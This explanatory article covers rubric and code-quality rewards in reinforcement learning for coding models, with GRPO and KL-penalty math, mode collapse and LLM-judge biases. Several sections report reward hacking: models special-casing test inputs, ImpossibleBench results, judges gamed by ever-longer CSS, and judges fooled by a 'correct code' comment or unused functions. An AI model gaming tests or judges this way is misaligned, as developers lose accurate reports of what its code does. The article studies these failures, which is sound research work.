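# Rubric and code-quality rewards, and whether they push models toward one style of solution

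## What are rubric and code-quality rewards, and why are they added?

Rubric rewards and code-quality rewards are scores used to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rubric reward comes from checking an answer against a written list of criteria and combining the results. A code-quality reward scores how a program is written rather than what it does, using features such as its readability, its structure or the number of warnings an automatic checker gives.

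Developers usually add rubric and code-quality scores to the older test-based reward, which comes from running a program against tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. They add them because a program can pass its tests and still be bloated, unreadable or fraudulent, and a reward for passing alone does nothing to discourage that. But rewarding some correct programs more than others may train a model to write every program in the same conventional way.

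Three claims are easily confused here: that models write similar programs, that quality rewards cause the similarity, and that the similarity does any harm. Models might write similar programs simply because they learned from the same public code, and uniform code may be what the person maintaining it wants.

### How reinforcement training works

Researchers call the model under training the policy. A common way to train it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes several answers; in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it wrote 16. Each answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and the method turns that reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

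$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass their tests and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the word fragments in the passing programs and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones. Another term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the one it started from. If all 16 programs pass, the test rewards alone give every program an advantage of zero, so the advantages depend entirely on any quality score added to the reward.

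Some developers use other methods. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a commercial coding model with PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect. PPO also makes outputs that score above the expected reward more likely.

Tests make an attractive reward because their results are hard to dispute. *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded code by running it on predefined test cases, and it avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies had exploited such models in long training runs. It did add one reward for form, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. This reward measured the proportion of words in the target language. It reduced performance slightly, but the developers kept it because people found the result easier to read.

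### Two programs that pass

Take a short task: write a function `is_prime(n)` that returns true when `n` is a prime number. The tests check five inputs. The answers for 2, 7 and 13 should be true, and those for 1 and 9 false. Here is a program that tries each possible divisor:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
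        d += 1
    return True
```

And here is one that looks the answer up:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (2, 7, 13)
```

Both earn full marks. The lookup program is wrong about 3, 5, 11 and every prime above 13.

Models sometimes write code that passes the tests without meeting the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, so only a program that broke the specification could pass. With one expected value changed in each task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software repositories, but only 2.9% of those drawn from programming contests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports similar behavior during training, where an automated review flagged 30% of one model's attempts for overfitting to visible tests. Those attempts passed less often than the average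 (52% against 60%).

An extra test on 11 would be enough to expose the lookup program. But no number of tests can distinguish the trial-division program from one that does the same job in eighty lines of copied branches, because the two behave identically. Developers therefore have reason to add a quality score both to catch cheating and to discourage messy code. Only the messy code is a style problem. The lookup program is a single line with no branches, and a style checker would find nothing wrong with it.

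### How sloppy is the code?

The evidence closest to working practice comes from *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches for real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed the patches much as they would any contribution, and were not told whether a human or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

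Poor style explains only part of those rejections. Some patches broke other code and some did not fix the issue, so half is an upper limit on the gain from better style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures the messiness of code written by coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and has to extend the code it wrote for the previous one. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, and the tests are hidden, so the agent decides how to structure the code. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add two more languages, then matching on the structure of code, then three further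 languages. Hard-coding Python at the start makes the second and fifth checkpoints harder.

The benchmark tracks two kinds of decay. Structural erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. Each function $f$ gets a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where $SLOC$ is its number of source lines and $CC$ its cyclomatic complexity, roughly one plus the number of branching points. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. A program with one 100-line function of complexity 16 (mass 160) and three 25-line functions of complexity 4 (mass 20 each) has an erosion of 160/220, or 73%. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines.

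Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the trajectories and verbosity during 75.5%. In one trajectory, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 as the agent handled seven command-line flags with seven near-identical pairs of branches and never wrote a helper. Orlanski and colleagues also ran both measures on 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19) and 2.0 times as eroded (0.68 against 0.34). Erosion rose less often in human projects, in 53% of them.

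The verbosity ratio is probably skewed somewhat in favor of human code, because the 137 patterns are partly based on habits already observed in agents. The quality figures also cover both correct and incorrect code, so they aren't strictly evidence about code that passes its tests. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints.

Asking for better code in the prompt helps, but only to a degree. A prompt that listed the patterns to avoid cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. However, the share of checkpoints it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and in most cases the code still got worse with each extension. This is a decent reason to try training models to prefer better code, though it doesn't prove that training will do better than prompting.

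Newer models seem to write cleaner code. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code, then ran current models on common benchmarks. Across thirteen of these models, maintainability and security rose with general capability, but efficiency did not. Poor code quality is probably less of a problem than it was in the earliest studies, one of which found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions. Kadam still concludes that passing tests is weak evidence that code is readable, efficient or secure.

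### Where a quality score comes from

The source that takes the least compute is a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and reports warnings about style, types, complexity or security. The two SlopCodeBench measures work this way. An analyser always gives the same result for the same code, whereas *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) points out that the scores of learned evaluators depend on the underlying model and may drift when that model changes. But an analyser's warning count doesn't depend on whether the code performs the task, so the lookup program would get a perfect score. Kadam found the same failure in real training, where some policies trained on a single automated quality signal learned to write trivial code.

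A judge, a language model that grades outputs, can take the task into account. In the simplest setup, it reads the prompt and the answer and returns one overall grade, say 7 out of 10. A competent judge would recognise the lookup program as a fraud. But it is much harder to tell why an answer got a 7, and Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several known biases in such judges, including a preference for longer answers.

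A rubric splits the grade into parts that a person can read. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the idea back to Constitutional AI in 2022, which used written principles to guide a model's feedback on other outputs, and to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned natural-language rules directly into rewards for safe behaviour. Wolfe doubts that any single paper deserves the credit, since judges' instructions had been growing more detailed for years. The name "rubrics as rewards", at any rate, comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who write the reward for an answer $\hat{y}$ to a prompt $x$ as a weighted sum:

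$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

For each of the $k$ criteria, the judge decides whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and $w_j$ is its weight. Gunjal and colleagues labelled criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. A test-based reward is the special case with a single criterion.

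A rubric for the prime-number task might look like this, with the docstring (a short description at the top of a function) as the optional extra:

| Criterion | Weight | Lookup | Trial division | Trial division with docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for every integer, tested or not | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No duplicated or dead code | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a docstring | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
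| Avoids special-casing test inputs | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **2.9** | **0.7/2.9 = 0.24** | **2.6/2.9 = 0.90** | **2.9/2.9 = 1.00** |

The rubric lowers the fraudulent program's score from full marks to 0.24, as its writer intended. It also gives scores that differ by 0.10 to two programs that compute the same thing in the same way. The docstring has the lowest weight in the rubric, but every program the policy writes for this prompt will still earn slightly more if it has one.

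Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. A stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's plain 1–10 grade. That version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one grade, which worked better than the formula with fixed weights. Using the same generic list for every prompt, with items such as concision, worked less well than writing criteria for each question. None of these experiments involved code, but the last result is relevant because it is easy to write a generic list for code, such as "readable, modular, documented", that applies to any program.

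### What developers of coding models reward

An ordinary test cannot check whether a web page's layout looks right, so the Qwen Team split each web page task into a checklist averaging 25.9 items. Functional items made up 38% of the checklist items, visual ones 13% and technical ones 7%. When the training judge saw only source code and screenshots, the model being trained learned to raise its score by writing increasingly long CSS and JavaScript. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Output length stayed stable when a program operated each page in a browser and the judge scored what happened.

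In KAT-Coder-V2.5, tests count most toward the reward. Fixed rules subtract points for things like repeated text and malformed tool calls, and a judge uses a rubric to score the agent's process, such as whether it reproduced the fault and ran the relevant tests after the fix. The developers consider style earlier, when they select training data by scoring attempts partly on how well they follow the repository's conventions and how small the patch is. By contrast, the instructions for writing rubrics in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) forbid separate criteria for duplication, helper functions, formatting or comments. A rubric reward for code therefore need not reward style, and not every coding model trained on rubrics is evidence about style.

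Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes a reward aimed squarely at quality. Cosine, a company that builds coding agents, trained its model Lumen Outpost from the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. In the training loop the model proposes an edit, the system verifies that the edit is correct and then grades its quality, and the final reward combines the two. Most of the quality signals are penalties, so a working solution still loses reward for:

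- structural complexity, such as needless branching, deep nesting or over-engineering;
- duplication, especially new logic where the codebase already has a utility for the job;
- dead code, such as unused variables and imports;
- deviation from the established conventions of the surrounding code.

Cosine also rewards small patches and the reuse of existing abstractions. It grades each edit inside a reconstruction of the surrounding codebase, because a grader can't tell from a function alone whether it duplicates other code. The company reports a gain of 5.6 percentage points over Kimi K2.6 on the Slop-Bench benchmark, but does not give the penalty weights.

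The penalty for deviation explicitly rewards conformity to the codebase the model is working in, so a policy that learned it perfectly would write differently in every repository. If quality rewards do produce one house style, penalties that are the same everywhere, such as the one for nesting, seem the likelier cause, at least in theory.

### Three levels of diversity

Whether a model's programs are "all alike" depends on what one compares. The trial-division program above can serve as the starting point, with three other correct programs set beside it. This one differs from it only on the surface, in names, comments and layout:

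```python
def is_prime(number):
    """Return True if number is prime."""
    # Integers below 2 are not prime.
    if number < 2:
        return False
    divisor = 2
    while divisor * divisor <= number:
        if number % divisor == 0:
            return False
        divisor += 1
    return True
```

The next differs in structure. It tries the same divisors in the same order, but a helper function now does the searching:

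```python
def has_divisor(n):
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return True
        d += 1
    return False

def is_prime(n):
    return n >= 2 and not has_divisor(n)
```

The last uses a different algorithm, the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out the multiples of each prime up to `n` and then checks whether `n` is still standing:

```python
def is_prime(n):
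    if n < 2:
        return False
    sieve = [True] * (n + 1)
    for p in range(2, n + 1):
        if sieve[p]:
            for m in range(p * p, n + 1, p):
                sieve[m] = False
    return sieve[n]
```

Surface, structural and algorithmic diversity describe how much a model's answers vary at each of these levels when it answers the same prompt many times. A model can vary a lot at one level and little at another. For example, it might put a docstring on everything it writes but use trial division in some answers and the sieve in others, or it might keep changing its names but never write a sieve. A related worry is template collapse, in which a model's answers to different prompts converge on one reusable layout.

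Quality criteria also affect different levels of a program. A point for docstrings affects the surface, and a penalty for long functions affects the structure. A criterion can also favour one algorithm over another because of how its code looks, though hardly anyone would intend that. By the usual count, the sieve has a cyclomatic complexity of 5 and the trial-division program 4, so a penalty proportional to complexity slightly favours trial division, even when a user needs to know which numbers up to a million are prime and would do far better to build one sieve and reuse it. Which of the three kinds of diversity, if any, does a quality reward narrow in practice?

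## How can a small preference for one style come to dominate?

In the prime-number rubric, a docstring is worth about 0.10, while the gap between plain trial division and the fraudulent lookup is 0.66. A bonus as small as the docstring's can still have a large effect, because the share of programs that end up with docstrings isn't proportional to it. That share depends on the strength of the KL penalty and on how GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

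### The bonus against the KL penalty

Suppose a model writes docstrings in 60% of its programs before training, all its programs are correct, and a docstring earns a bonus $d$. Let $p$ be the share of programs with docstrings after training. The training objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty, with $\beta$ as the penalty's strength. Leaving out the reward for passing, which is the same for every program, that gives

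$$J(p) = p\,d - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.6} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.4}\right]$$

The bracket is the KL divergence. It is zero at $p = 0.6$ and grows as $p$ moves away in either direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best $p$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{d/\beta}$$

The bonus multiplies the odds of the favoured style by $\exp(d/\beta)$. With $d = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 2.7, and the share of programs with docstrings rises from 60% to about 80%. With the same bonus and $\beta = 0.02$, the multiplier is 148, and the share rises to more than 99.5%. A style that began at 5% would reach 89% with that multiplier.

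The penalty has little effect because the model started out writing docstrings 60% of the time. Raising that to 100% adds only 0.51 to the divergence, since $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$. At $\beta = 0.02$, this increases the penalty by 0.01, while the extra docstrings increase the reward by 0.04.

The same reasoning works for any set of answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy gives each answer its starting probability times exp(reward/$\beta$), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Without a KL penalty, any positive bonus for docstrings makes "always write a docstring" the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward. On that account, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure, and developers have to tune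 it carefully to prevent collapse.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) is the published analysis closest to this derivation. Mode collapse means that a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few of the many good answers. The paper starts from the same formula and also concludes that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Its example of weak regularisation is $\beta = 0.001$. At that value, a bonus of 0.005 raises the frequency of docstrings from 60% to more than 99.5%.

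GX-Chen and colleagues argue that equal rewards also tend to produce a target with a single mode. This is compatible with the formula, in which $d = 0$ gives a multiplier of exactly 1 and leaves the odds at 60/40. Equal rewards preserve whatever imbalance the model started with, so a model that used trial division 98% of the time would go on doing so. GX-Chen and colleagues count that as collapse because the sieve is just as good an answer. Keeping the same odds isn't the narrowing that critics of quality rewards allege, though. At the optimum, narrowing relative to the starting model requires a difference in reward or some other cause.

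Researchers also disagree about the form of the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the usual form, reverse KL, which averages over the answers the trained policy writes. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so the penalty becomes infinite if the trained policy completely drops a style that the starting model used. In their tests, including one on the style of SQL queries, forward KL kept more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, however, that forward KL only changes the family of possible targets, and that these targets can also be narrow.

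The docstring example suggests that both are partly right. At $\beta = 0.02$ and $d = 0.1$, replacing reverse KL with forward KL lowers the optimal share of docstrings from over 99.5% to 93%. At $\beta = 0.001$, the share is above 99.5% even with forward KL. The form of the penalty matters, but changing it doesn't keep the other style common when the bonus is large compared with $\beta$.

### Collapse without a bonus

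Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the case where the reward is only pass or fail. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting model with its failing answers removed, and the passing answers keep their relative frequencies. So if the policy could reach that optimum, a purely test-based reward should not narrow the choice among correct programs.

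Real networks can represent only some distributions, and may not be able to represent the filtered one. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them valid. One policy keeps the valid answers in almost the right proportions but gives a valid answer only 93% of the time. Another gives a valid answer 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer, even though the reward doesn't favour that answer over the other valid ones. When $\beta$ is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective because its five-point advantage in validity outweighs the KL penalty.

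A model can also lose variety during training, before it reaches the optimum. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO as a competition between good and bad answers and finds that one good answer eventually dominates unless all the good answers start with exactly the same probability. This is roughly because an answer that is sampled more often is also reinforced more often.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a related result for GRPO and two of its variants in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They group answers into strategies according to whether an update that reinforces one answer also reinforces the others. On a set of maths problems, these groups corresponded to recognisably different solution methods, so the strategies are closer to algorithms than to docstrings. Under their assumptions about learning rate and answer length, training puts nearly all the probability on one strategy,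 even though the reward checks only the final answer. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Once the reward gap divided by $\beta$ passes some finite threshold, the best strategy gets almost all the probability. In the docstring example, the threshold for a 99% share is 4.2.

This makes it harder to attribute a loss of variety to a quality reward. A policy trained only to pass tests might have lost variety too, so an experiment needs a control run without the quality reward.

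### When every program passes

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can greatly amplify a small bonus. Suppose the policy writes eight programs that all pass, and four earn a style bonus of 0.05 for including a docstring. The rewards are 1.05 and 1.00, with a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same in a group with no style bonus where four programs pass and four fail. A missing docstring in the first group therefore counts as much as a failed test in the second. A bonus of 0.005 would have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus.

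If four of the eight programs fail and two of the four that pass earn the bonus, the failures raise the standard deviation to 0.51. The advantages are +1.05 for passing with a docstring, +0.95 for passing without one and −1.00 for failing. The same bonus now separates the advantages of the passing programs by only about 0.1.

Style pressure is therefore strongest on problems the model already solves, and successful training makes such problems more common. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run that rewarded both correctness and short answers. Over the last 20 steps, every answer was correct in 16% of the groups of maths answers used in updates.

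Dividing by the group's standard deviation also penalizes exceptions heavily. If seven of eight passing programs have a docstring, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, although such groups become rarer as the style spreads. The pressure stops only when all eight have one. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge's score does not help rank the answers in a group when it is the same for all of them. It also argues that a nearly constant score adds almost nothing, but that holds only while something else in the group varies. If every program passes, the division magnifies whatever small difference remains.

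The division also weakens the protection from the KL penalty, because the $\exp(d/\beta)$ formula holds only if rewards enter the objective unscaled. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that, after the division, training on a pass/fail reward in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the share of answers that earn the reward. On a problem the model always solves, the docstring bonus works like a pass/fail reward, whatever its size. Raising the share of answers with docstrings from 60% to 100% then adds 1.37 to the objective, while the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ subtracts 0.05. The optimum for that problem moves from 80% docstrings to almost 100%.

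Some developers do train under these conditions. The rubric experiments in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sampled eight answers per prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation and had no effective KL penalty. They scored medical conversations, where differences in substance usually keep the standard deviation high. When a coding model's answers all pass the tests, the test results add nothing to the standard deviation.

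Amplifying a small preference isn't always bad. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) added a score for the pattern of a model's uncertainty across its reasoning. They capped the adjustment at 0.05 so it could never outrank agreement with the majority answer, and they note that its coefficient roughly cancels in unanimous groups, as in the docstring example. Average accuracy on four maths and science benchmarks still rose by 2.08 percentage points over training without the score. The amplification also doesn't usually make training diverge. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to make recommendations, reports that one run diverged under fractional rewards and another, with a control on length, trained normally. It calls the extreme amplification "a worst case, not a typical outcome".

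### Changing the normalisation

The obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, in a method called Dr. GRPO. They were addressing a different problem, which is that the division gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, where nearly all answers get the same reward. Without the division, a style bonus of 0.05 puts one passing program 0.05 ahead of another, whether or not the rest of the group passes.

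Dr. GRPO also sets $\beta$ to zero, which removes the KL penalty, the other restraint on style. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based check doesn't need it. That argument is reasonable for tests, but it doesn't apply to a reward that includes a judge's opinion of the code.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately before taking a weighted sum. This is meant to preserve information that GRPO loses. In a group of two answers, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same GRPO advantages as 0 and 2, so an answer that meets both goals gets no more credit than one that meets a single goal. The table applies the three methods to the two groups of eight programs, with only passing programs eligible for the bonus.

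| Method | All pass: gap between styles | Four fail: gap between styles among passing programs | Four fail: gap between passing without the bonus and failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GDPO, style weight 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.00 |

GDPO then rescales the whole batch, which changes all its gaps in the same proportion. The weight therefore still limits the reward's influence, and a style reward with a weight of 0.05 stays small even when every program passes. But the size of the raw difference still cancels out. Leng and colleagues describe eight correct answers, one of which scores lower than the rest on a secondary reward. With all weights set to 1, that answer gets −2.47 whether the shortfall is 0.5 or 0.01, while a wrong answer in an evenly split group gets only −1.87.

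Giving a reward a low weight doesn't always limit its influence. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model on maths with rewards for correctness and for staying under a length limit, the length reward was easier to earn, and the model maximised it within about 100 steps. Cutting its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the limit. A clear change on the hardest benchmark came only at 0.25. Generic style criteria are also easy to satisfy, so they may behave the same way.

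Experiments disagree about whether dropping the division helps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used a learned reward model on open-ended tasks and found that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. The paper attributes this to noise in such rewards, which the division amplifies. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' experiment on calling software tools, the smaller of two models used the required format 76% of the time after ordinary GRPO and 0% without the division, with similar accuracy on the calls themselves. The format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3, so the division may have given format enough weight for the model to learn it. If so, the division would teach an arbitrary house style just as effectively as a useful format.

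A common safeguard is to give the secondary reward only to correct answers. This prevents a tidy but broken program from being rewarded for its style, but it makes no difference in a group where every program passes. Leng and colleagues go further and make the secondary reward equal for all answers with a perfect main score. In their comparison, leaving the secondary rewards out of GDPO raised maths scores by 7.9 points and lowered writing scores by 5.3, and their method did better on average than GDPO with or without those rewards. Equalizing the rewards would defeat the purpose of a code-quality score, however, because developers add it to distinguish between programs that pass.

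### From docstrings to algorithms

These calculations describe what the objective favours, and a real training run may stop long before reaching that point. A style also comes to dominate only if the preference for it is consistent across many prompts. If a judge's scores are mostly noise, the division magnifies the noise too, but the noise pushes the model towards docstrings on one prompt and away from them on the next.

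Even then, a bonus for a surface feature need not affect the choice of algorithm. Suppose a model solves the prime-number task by trial division 70% of the time and with a sieve 30% of the time, and 60% of its programs have docstrings whichever method they use. At the optimum, a docstring bonus changes the share of programs with docstrings but not the 70/30 split.

The result is different if the two features are correlated. Suppose 75% of the trial-division programs have docstrings but only 25% of the sieves do, so that 60% of all programs still have them. With $d = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the sieve's share falls from 30% to about 13%, although no criterion concerns algorithms. If sieves had docstrings more often than trial-division programs, the same bonus would make sieves more common. A network might also learn to put docstrings on its sieves, since one set of parameters produces both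 kinds of program. The formula doesn't determine which of these happens in a given model.

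## What do judges reward when two programs do the same thing?

A small bonus can spread a style only if the judge awards it consistently, so it matters which features of a program raise a judge's score. In experiments, judges responded to features that don't affect a program's behaviour, and some of the features they favoured were unconventional, although one might expect judges to prefer conventional code.

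### Six edits that leave behaviour unchanged

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem they picked one correct and one incorrect program written by people, 2,000 programs in all, and stripped out the comments. They then tried six edits, one at a time:

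- a comment reading "correct code";
- a comment crediting the program to an expert;
- a comment attributing it to a beginner;
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the program does;
- random 24-letter strings in place of the variable names;
- an unused function at the top, taken from a solution to another problem.

Six judges read the task and the program, reasoned step by step and labeled the program correct or incorrect. Since no edit changes what a program does, a reliable judge would approve the same programs before and after the edits. The table gives the share of Python programs that each of three judges approved, with correct programs before the slash and incorrect ones after it.

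| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% / 36.9% | 79.7% / 36.5% | 64.2% / 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% / 49.0% | 88.1% / 48.2% | 82.8% / 34.7% |
| Expert author | 84.6% / 39.2% | 81.3% / 39.8% | 63.2% / 18.7% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% / 29.0% | 76.0% / 32.2% | 53.2% / 13.2% |
| Misleading comments | 60.5% / 17.5% | 68.8% / 23.5% | 48.7% / 14.5% |
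| Random names | 87.3% / 44.6% | 84.3% / 48.2% | 73.0% / 31.0% |
| One unused function | 77.7% / 32.8% | 81.6% / 43.2% | 60.7% / 19.8% |

The "correct code" comment raised every judge's approval rate for both correct and incorrect programs in every language. Among the bigger judges, its largest effect on correct Python programs was on Llama 3.1 70B, whose approval rate rose from 49.0% to 83.3%. The comment raised approval more than an expert's name did, even though it contains no evidence that the code is correct.

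GPT-4o's biggest drop was 26.7 percentage points, from 86.5% to 59.8%, on correct Java programs with misleading comments. This drop reflects misinformation more than style. A comment that misdescribes the code is a defect, and a reviewer grading quality should mark it down, but the judges wrongly concluded that the program didn't work.

Random variable names made verdicts more favourable in 80% of the comparisons across judges and languages, even though a name like `zhVMfD` is harder for a person to follow than `total_sum`. Moon and colleagues also varied the length of the random names for one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on Python. One-letter names made it harsher, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the leniency grew with length.

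Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication. Obscure names may also make it harder to find faults in the program, real or imagined. One of their worked examples fits this second explanation. The judge's reasoning went wrong when the program had random names, whereas after a "correct code" or expert comment it reasoned soundly about a faulty program and still approved it.

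Adding one unused function had no consistent effect on approval rates, but adding several raised them, at least on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Eight unused functions made correct Python programs almost six times as long and raised their approval rate from 79.7% to 89.3%. The rate for incorrect programs rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. This looks like length bias, a tendency to score longer answers more highly, although the edit also changed the code's apparent complexity. A static analyser would have penalized the unused functions as dead code.

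Asking the judge to write test cases and reason through them helped only somewhat. On Python, the average shift for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 5.2 points to 4.2 on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones. But the model's accuracy on unedited programs fell from about 72% to 67%, and the "correct code" comment still raised approval of correct programs by 8 points.

These results show that judges have preferences about presentation that don't always favour conventional code. They don't show how the same judges would score quality. A rubric item such as "uses descriptive names" might well have reversed the result for random names. The judges were also poor at judging correctness, since GPT-4o approved more than a third of the incorrect Python programs before any edit. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025)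 reports a separate test on 2,686 Java and Python functions, in which the older GPT-4-turbo judged half of the wrong implementations to be correct.

### Telling a judge that code is conventional

Moon and colleagues used judges from 2024 and early 2025. A later study, *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), kept the code the same and changed how the prompt described it. A judge had to choose the better of two answers to the same problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The researchers attached a label to the first answer, whether or not the label was true, and ran the comparison twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second.

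One label presented the first answer as the conventional one, describing it as following a standard expert handbook and the second as taking a "non-canonical approach". The next table shows how often two small judges chose the first answer on code-generation problems, averaged over both orders. The correct answer came first in exactly half of the comparisons, so a perfect judge would choose the first answer 50% of the time in every row.

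| Label on the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 46% |
| Follows a standard handbook | 77% | 50% |
| Long and highly detailed | 29% | 39% |
| From the judge's own model family | 59% | 47% |
| Confident in tone | 92% | 55% |

The handbook label moved the coding model by 19 points and the general model by 4. The general model's figures are less reliable because it returned a usable verdict in only about 44% of cases. To save money, Zhao and colleagues always put the correct answer first for a third judge, which they identify only as "GPT". Labelling that answer as the standard approach raised accuracy from 80% to 84% on code generation and from 83% to 88% on code repair, but lowered it from 77% to 69% on choosing between unit tests.

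So a judge may favour code that someone has described as conventional. These results don't show whether it would recognise and favour conventional code without that description. They also don't show how current judges behave, because two of the three judges are small open models and the third can't be tied to a particular generation.

Stronger judges should be harder to sway about correctness. The unnamed GPT model was right about 97% of the time on easy code-generation problems and 60% of the time on hard ones. Labelling the correct answer as long lowered its accuracy by 8 points on the easy problems and 14 on the hard ones, and a stronger judge would find more of the problems easy. This reasoning probably doesn't apply to quality scores, because when two programs both work, there may be no right answer about which is better written, however capable the judge is.

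### Length and self-preference

In one of the two studies, padding a program with unused functions made one judge more favourable. In the other, calling an answer long and detailed made all three of Zhao and colleagues' judges less likely to choose it on code-generation problems. The judges and the questions were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that a judge's response to the word "long" is a bad guide to its response to long code. A developer therefore learns little about what a judge will reward by asking whether it likes verbose programs.

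Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour outputs like its own. Telling the judges that an answer came from their own model family had almost no effect. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes self-preference as a response to resemblance, which a false label doesn't create. A real test would compare equally good programs written by the judge's own family and by others, without labels.

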